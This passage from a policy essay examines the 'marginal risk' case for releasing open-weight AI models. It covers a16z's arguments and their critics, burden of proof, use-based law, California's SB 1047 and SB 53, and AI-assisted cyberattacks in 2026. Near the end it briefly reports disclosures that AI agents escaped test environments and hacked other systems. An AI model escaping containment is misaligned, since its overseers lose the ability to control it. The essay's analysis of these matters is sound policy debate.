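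Companies with closed models use the same reasoning. According to a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of them referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk sensible in general but object to measuring it against competitors' models. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

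OpenAI's policy at the time was the most cautious. If another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Williams and colleagues think standards could fall even with such conditions. One reckless company could set off a rapid decline as the others follow it, or many companies could make small reductions that nobody adds up.

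The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the moral objection more forcefully. It describes a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that this would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were just as careless. The post also points out that developers can shrink the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. In the example of the ten releases, a developer who split a 10% increase between two models could report less than 5% for each.

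A commenter replied with a calculation that shows how much marginal and total risk can differ. In its example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and there is a 90% chance that the first one built kills everyone. The total risk is about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. A government would therefore reduce the risk very little by stopping only the third developer, but would remove nearly all of it by stopping all three.

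The accumulation objection does little to weaken the 2024 form of a16z's argument, because comparing each model with a fixed baseline of ordinary networked software would count all ten increases. The objection does apply if "today's computer systems" means whatever people can already download when each model is released. Ten years of releases could then pass without any single one adding enough risk to justify a new rule.

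### When an equal model is already public

The best defence of the newer baseline is that nobody can undo the earlier releases. If criminals already have an equally capable open model on their own machines, withholding another takes nothing away from them and adds very little safety, while legitimate users lose a product they might have preferred. The slow accumulation of risk is a reason to have acted sooner, or to strengthen defences now, but it does not increase the risk that the next release adds.

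The defence holds only if the public model is just as useful for the misuse in question, and remains so after attackers have modified both models. Overall rankings are a poor guide to this. Beam came first on the pathogen test but eighth of 13 on a broader test of molecular biology. Williams and colleagues stress how little companies know about their competitors' capabilities and safeguards. This matters less when the competitor's model is open, because anyone can download and test it, as OpenAI did with the three Chinese models.

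Attackers also have to know about the other model and be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues doubt that this always holds, since some attackers will use whichever model is best known, and an open model can be harder to set up than a closed service. They think it even less likely that a second model gives attackers no extra help, because two models with different strengths can do more together than either alone. Their brief is about lowering safeguards, but the same conditions apply to publishing weights. A new open model can add risk without being more capable than existing models if it is cheaper or easier to run.

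The defence mostly fails for accidents. If a model gives harmful medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a second model with the same fault can reach people who never used the first. The defence is also weaker when the equal model is closed, because the developer can still improve that model's safeguards or withdraw it.

The right baseline depends above all on who is deciding. A company asked to withhold a model can reasonably answer that someone else has already released a similar one, but that is a poor answer to a rule that would have bound every developer before the first such model appeared. a16z can reply that no American law binds every developer. If Casado is roughly right that most of the startups he meets that use open models use Chinese ones, a rule in California or Washington would leave those models in circulation. That reply works for American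 models that match or trail the Chinese ones, but it gives no reason to publish a model that is ahead of everything already available.

Tse and colleagues make a similar distinction. They would ask for the most intensive testing and outside audits when an open model exceeds the best closed ones, and only light measures when it is well below them. Z.AI took an intermediate course with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

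## When evidence is missing, who has to prove what

Even if nobody has shown that AI adds to existing risks, lawmakers must decide who bears the burden of proof before they can conclude that governments should leave development alone. Casado places it on those who want new rules, while his critics would place part of it on developers, who know most about their own models.

### Casado's case for waiting

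Casado relies mainly on the history of the internet. In 2024 he told The Cognitive Revolution that early worms had disabled computers in hospitals and affected patients. Worms were a new form of attack that required connected computers. The internet also upset American defence doctrine, because the countries that relied on it most became the most vulnerable. Casado said policymakers debated these problems for years, then regulated the industries and applications that used the internet and left the technology itself open. He saw no reason to treat AI more strictly when it had done nothing comparable.

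Labenz replied that AI differs from earlier software because developers train models instead of engineering them, and often don't know at release what a model can do. Casado answered that nobody understood the internet either. Its designers worried that computers would all respond to congestion in the same way at the same moment and bring down the network. Engineers learned to manage systems they could not predict, and he expects them to do so again.

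Casado also argues that precaution causes harm. In his Fortune article, he pointed to cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. If a rule delays such systems, some people will die who would have lived, although nobody will be able to identify them.

A rule aimed at an undefined risk may also miss it. Casado cites proposals to build back doors into phones and encryption, which he says have failed every time and may even weaken security. On a16z's podcast in January 2026, Ramaswamy said that nobody in 1998 could have written sensible rules for social media, because nobody knew what it would become.

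These are good reasons to demand strong evidence for an expensive rule, but not for every rule. Suppose a disaster would cost $4 billion and a rule would prevent it half the time. If the rule costs $20 million a year, it is worth having once the yearly chance of disaster exceeds 1%. If it costs $1 billion a year, the chance has to exceed 50%. Casado could object that lawmakers who don't understand the risk can't know whether the rule would prevent half the disasters or none. He would be right, and that is a reason to start with cheap rules that would produce the missing information.

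Casado does not reject every restriction imposed before any misuse occurs. In the same article, he wrote that export controls on computer chips had "limited but likely positive outcomes". Those controls limit who can obtain the hardware, regardless of how the buyer would use it.

### Why the evidence may be missing

A lack of evidence counts against a risk only if somebody would probably have found evidence had the risk been real. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell doubt that this holds for AI, because developers control much of what outsiders could learn. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.

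Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and his co-authors quote legal advice against writing down the dangers of a company's products, because the documents may later help an opponent in court. If outsiders have to prove that a risk exists, a developer that never looks for it is better off than one that looks and finds something. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights.

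The three researchers distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They agree with Casado that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by independent experts, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI.

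Critics also compare calls for more evidence about AI to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. That history can't show that asking for evidence is wrong. Casado has said that a venture capitalist should have a voice in the debate but not drive it, and he hoped academics would inform policymakers instead (Fortune, 2024). But academics can have interests too. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, five of the 17 academics who called for evidence-based policy in September 2024 had business affiliations that their article didn't list. The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

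The case for process regulation is weakest on the burden it places on developers. Casper and his co-authors call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", which may be true of a form that a large company fills in once. But their list also includes regular reports on how people use a model after release, which the developer of an open model may be unable to write.

### Weights that nobody can recall

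The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

Waiting for evidence of harm is more dangerous with open models because nobody can recall published weights. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release can only warn the people who have downloaded the model. Developers can therefore recover more easily from holding back a harmless model for three months of testing than from publishing a dangerous one.

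This supports testing before release more than it supports a permanent ban, and it matters most for a model that is ahead of everything already public. An irreversible release doesn't always cause irreversible harm. The computer worms of the early 2000s mostly died out later that decade as Microsoft's software became more secure, even though nobody could delete every copy of their code. But defenders can't protect a population against a new biological virus by sending out an update.

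On the 2026 podcast, Perault said some people believe that governments tried waiting for research on social media and that it didn't work. His colleague Casado replied that social media is a use of the internet, and that hardly anyone would have given up the internet to avoid social media. That is a good answer to someone who wants to stop AI development, but it doesn't address the position of someone who would let a developer publish a model after testing it.

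### What use rules can do

a16z's alternative is to rely on use rules, which have real advantages. A law against fraud needs no definition of AI, and it covers a criminal who imitates a relative's voice himself as well as one who has a model do it. It places no burden on people who use models honestly. It can also deter, provided that criminals expect the police to catch them.

That condition becomes harder to meet when attacks multiply. Suppose investigators can solve 50 computer crimes a year. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks, they face a 5% chance of punishment for each. If AI lets them carry out 10,000 and investigators can still solve only 50, the chance falls to 0.5%. Every attack is still illegal, but the law deters much less. Premise 1, that existing law already covers harm done with computers, can therefore be true only in the sense that the law forbids such harm. Investigators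 may use AI to solve more cases, but they may not keep up.

Rules on how AI is used also depend on finding attackers and bringing them to court, which is difficult when they are anonymous or live in a country that won't extradite them. When the FBI warned in December 2026 about attackers using AI against governments and companies, it announced no arrests or charges and did not identify anyone responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Investigations take time, so arrests may follow.

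Even a conviction may come too late to remedy the harm. A court can order a fraudster to repay his victims, but no sentence or payment makes up for an attack that kills thousands of people. A person prepared to die in such an attack is also hard to deter, and if he prepares it with an open model on his own computer, the police may learn of the plan only when he carries it out.

In some of Casado's own examples of regulated software, such as aircraft and many medical devices, makers have to satisfy a regulator before anyone may use their products, rather than just face punishment afterwards. Casado accepts these rules because they apply to a particular setting, such as a computer inside an aeroplane. A general-purpose open model has no particular setting, so no such regulator examines it before its release. If an agency later approves a medical product built on the model, that doesn't stop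 a criminal from using the same model for something else.

### The precedent of security tools

Casado's closest parallel to open models comes from computer security. When Labenz asked on The Cognitive Revolution whether Meta should be held responsible if its open model helps a fraudster, Casado recalled the early disputes over Nmap and Metasploit. Nmap scans networks for weak points, and Metasploit can also exploit the ones it finds. Criminals used such tools, but so did the people defending networks, and companies such as Tenable grew out of them. Society decided to pursue the criminals, not the toolmakers.

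Casado considers his own position stricter than that precedent. Metasploit's developers built it to exploit weaknesses and still escaped liability, but Casado would hold people responsible for a model they deliberately trained for crime. Ramaswamy described American law similarly on a16z's podcast. He said that writing malware is not a crime, because the same code can help a company test its defences, but that sending it to compromise someone's computer is. He admitted that some bad actors still get through.

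The precedent is a strong argument against making developers of general-purpose models liable for every misuse, but it is less convincing as evidence of a general principle that the law doesn't regulate tools. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a hacking tool believing that someone will probably use it for a crime. American copyright law bans trade in tools designed mainly to break copy protection. These laws are close to Casado's exception for tools with a criminal purpose, but they still regulate tools. Casado also mentioned that the United States doesn't hold gun makers liable, and Labenz replied that the country is an outlier. Most of that protection was a political choice that Congress made in a 2005 statute.

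ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI to test the security of computer systems, is a recent test of whether the precedent holds for AI. Attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). The software-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October, but a search of internet data up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 (90%) had first appeared after 8 October.

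Some of those panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the count can't be read as the number of criminals using ARTEX. Casado could say that ARTEX, like Metasploit, is a tool that defenders also need. His critics could say that removing it in October achieved little because people already had copies. Both are right, and the case shows why the timing of a rule matters. But ARTEX is a program that directs AI models, not a model itself, so a rule on publishing weights might not have covered it.

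### A marginal-risk test inside a development rule

Casado treats marginal risk as something lawmakers must understand before they write a rule on AI development. Lawmakers can also write the comparison with existing sources into the rule and leave developers to make it, as the final text of SB 1047 did. The bill excluded harm from information a model gave out if that information was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources, so a developer would not have been responsible for a model that merely repeated an encyclopaedia.

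California kept the idea in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

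The two exclusions use different baselines. SB 1047 would have let a developer point to anything except models large enough for the bill to cover, so smaller AI models stayed in the comparison. SB 53 doesn't let a developer point to any other foundation model, so its baseline doesn't rise with each model release, and it is close to the one in Casado's 2024 test.

Neither exclusion covers everything a model might add. Both concern information, so they don't apply to an AI agent that carries out a cyberattack by itself. A model may also collect scattered public facts, explain them and correct a user's mistakes. It could be hard to decide whether the result was already public "in a substantially similar form".

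The exclusions also leave the developer's other duties in place, such as SB 1047's safety plan and yearly audits. SB 53 requires less. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. These duties apply to open models too, but SB 53 has neither SB 1047's shutdown duty nor its liability for critical harm.

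Casado's complaint about compute thresholds applies to both texts, since a marginal-risk test doesn't make computation a better measure of danger. But mistakenly covering a harmless model is less of a burden under SB 53, where the developer would have to publish some unnecessary documents.

### The cyberattacks of 2026

In September 2026, Casado again compared AI with the internet's early years. On the a16z podcast *Databricks CEO on AI Pacing, Cyber Risk, and the Enterprise*, he told Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of the data company Databricks, that AI had caused nothing "commensurate with the early days of worms".

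The evidence changed within weeks, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using AI agents, which work faster and search more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. The agency attributed the low cost largely to the wide availability of the attack software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

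The FBI's warning followed on 5 December. It described AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were.

Casado can find support in the NCSC's account. The agency wrote that none of the weaknesses under attack were "new or novel", and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. If marginal risk means a new class of risk, these attacks aren't evidence of one. The agency's advice also concerns the defences of likely targets, not the release of models.

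His critics can cite the same account. The NCSC compared attackers who have the new tools with attackers who don't, and found "an uplift in capability". If marginal risk is an amount, as Kapoor and colleagues define it, more attacks at a lower cost are evidence that AI has added some risk. David Chismon, one of the NCSC officials behind the November report, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. In December, the agency published another post, titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

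a16z's own newsletter is also more worried than Casado's remark to Ghodsi would suggest. In November, Lackey (2026), in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*, described a "radical change in the economics of offense" and predicted that internet worms would return. He thinks AI now finds weaknesses faster than companies can repair them. His remedies are better testing and faster repairs, which fits the firm's preference for strengthening defences over restricting models.

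Casado's remark may still hold in terms of damage, since neither agency described an AI-assisted attack on the scale of the 1988 worm. But the comparison with worms creates a difficulty for his argument, because he uses them both as a level of harm that AI hasn't reached and as proof that governments were right to leave the technology alone after such harm occurred. If both claims are correct, AI could cause as much damage as the worms did and he would still oppose development rules.

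He has suggested a different condition that avoids this. On the 2026 podcast, he said that governments might discuss rules on development if someone built something they "couldn't contain". Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December. It is debatable whether this meets Casado's condition, since an agent that escapes one test may still be controllable. But the risk arises during development, before the model has outside users who could be punished under a rule on use, and it is not specific to open models.

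No one knows how much open models contributed to the rise in attacks. The NCSC mentioned both open models and illegal resellers without saying how many attackers used each. Lackey dates the change in the economics of attack to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are closed models. The available records are also likely to miss abuse of open models more often, because only the company behind a closed model can detect abuse and report it.

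Even if investigators knew exactly what share of attacks used open models, they couldn't work out the marginal risk of publishing weights from that alone. Suppose attackers used open models in 60% of cases. If most of those attackers could have bought access to a closed model from a reseller for a little more money, open models would have added far less than 60% of the harm. If resellers' customers regularly lost their access and had to start again, open models might have added most of it. Investigators would need to know which models attackers used, what they paid, and how often a closed model's developer had already cut them off.
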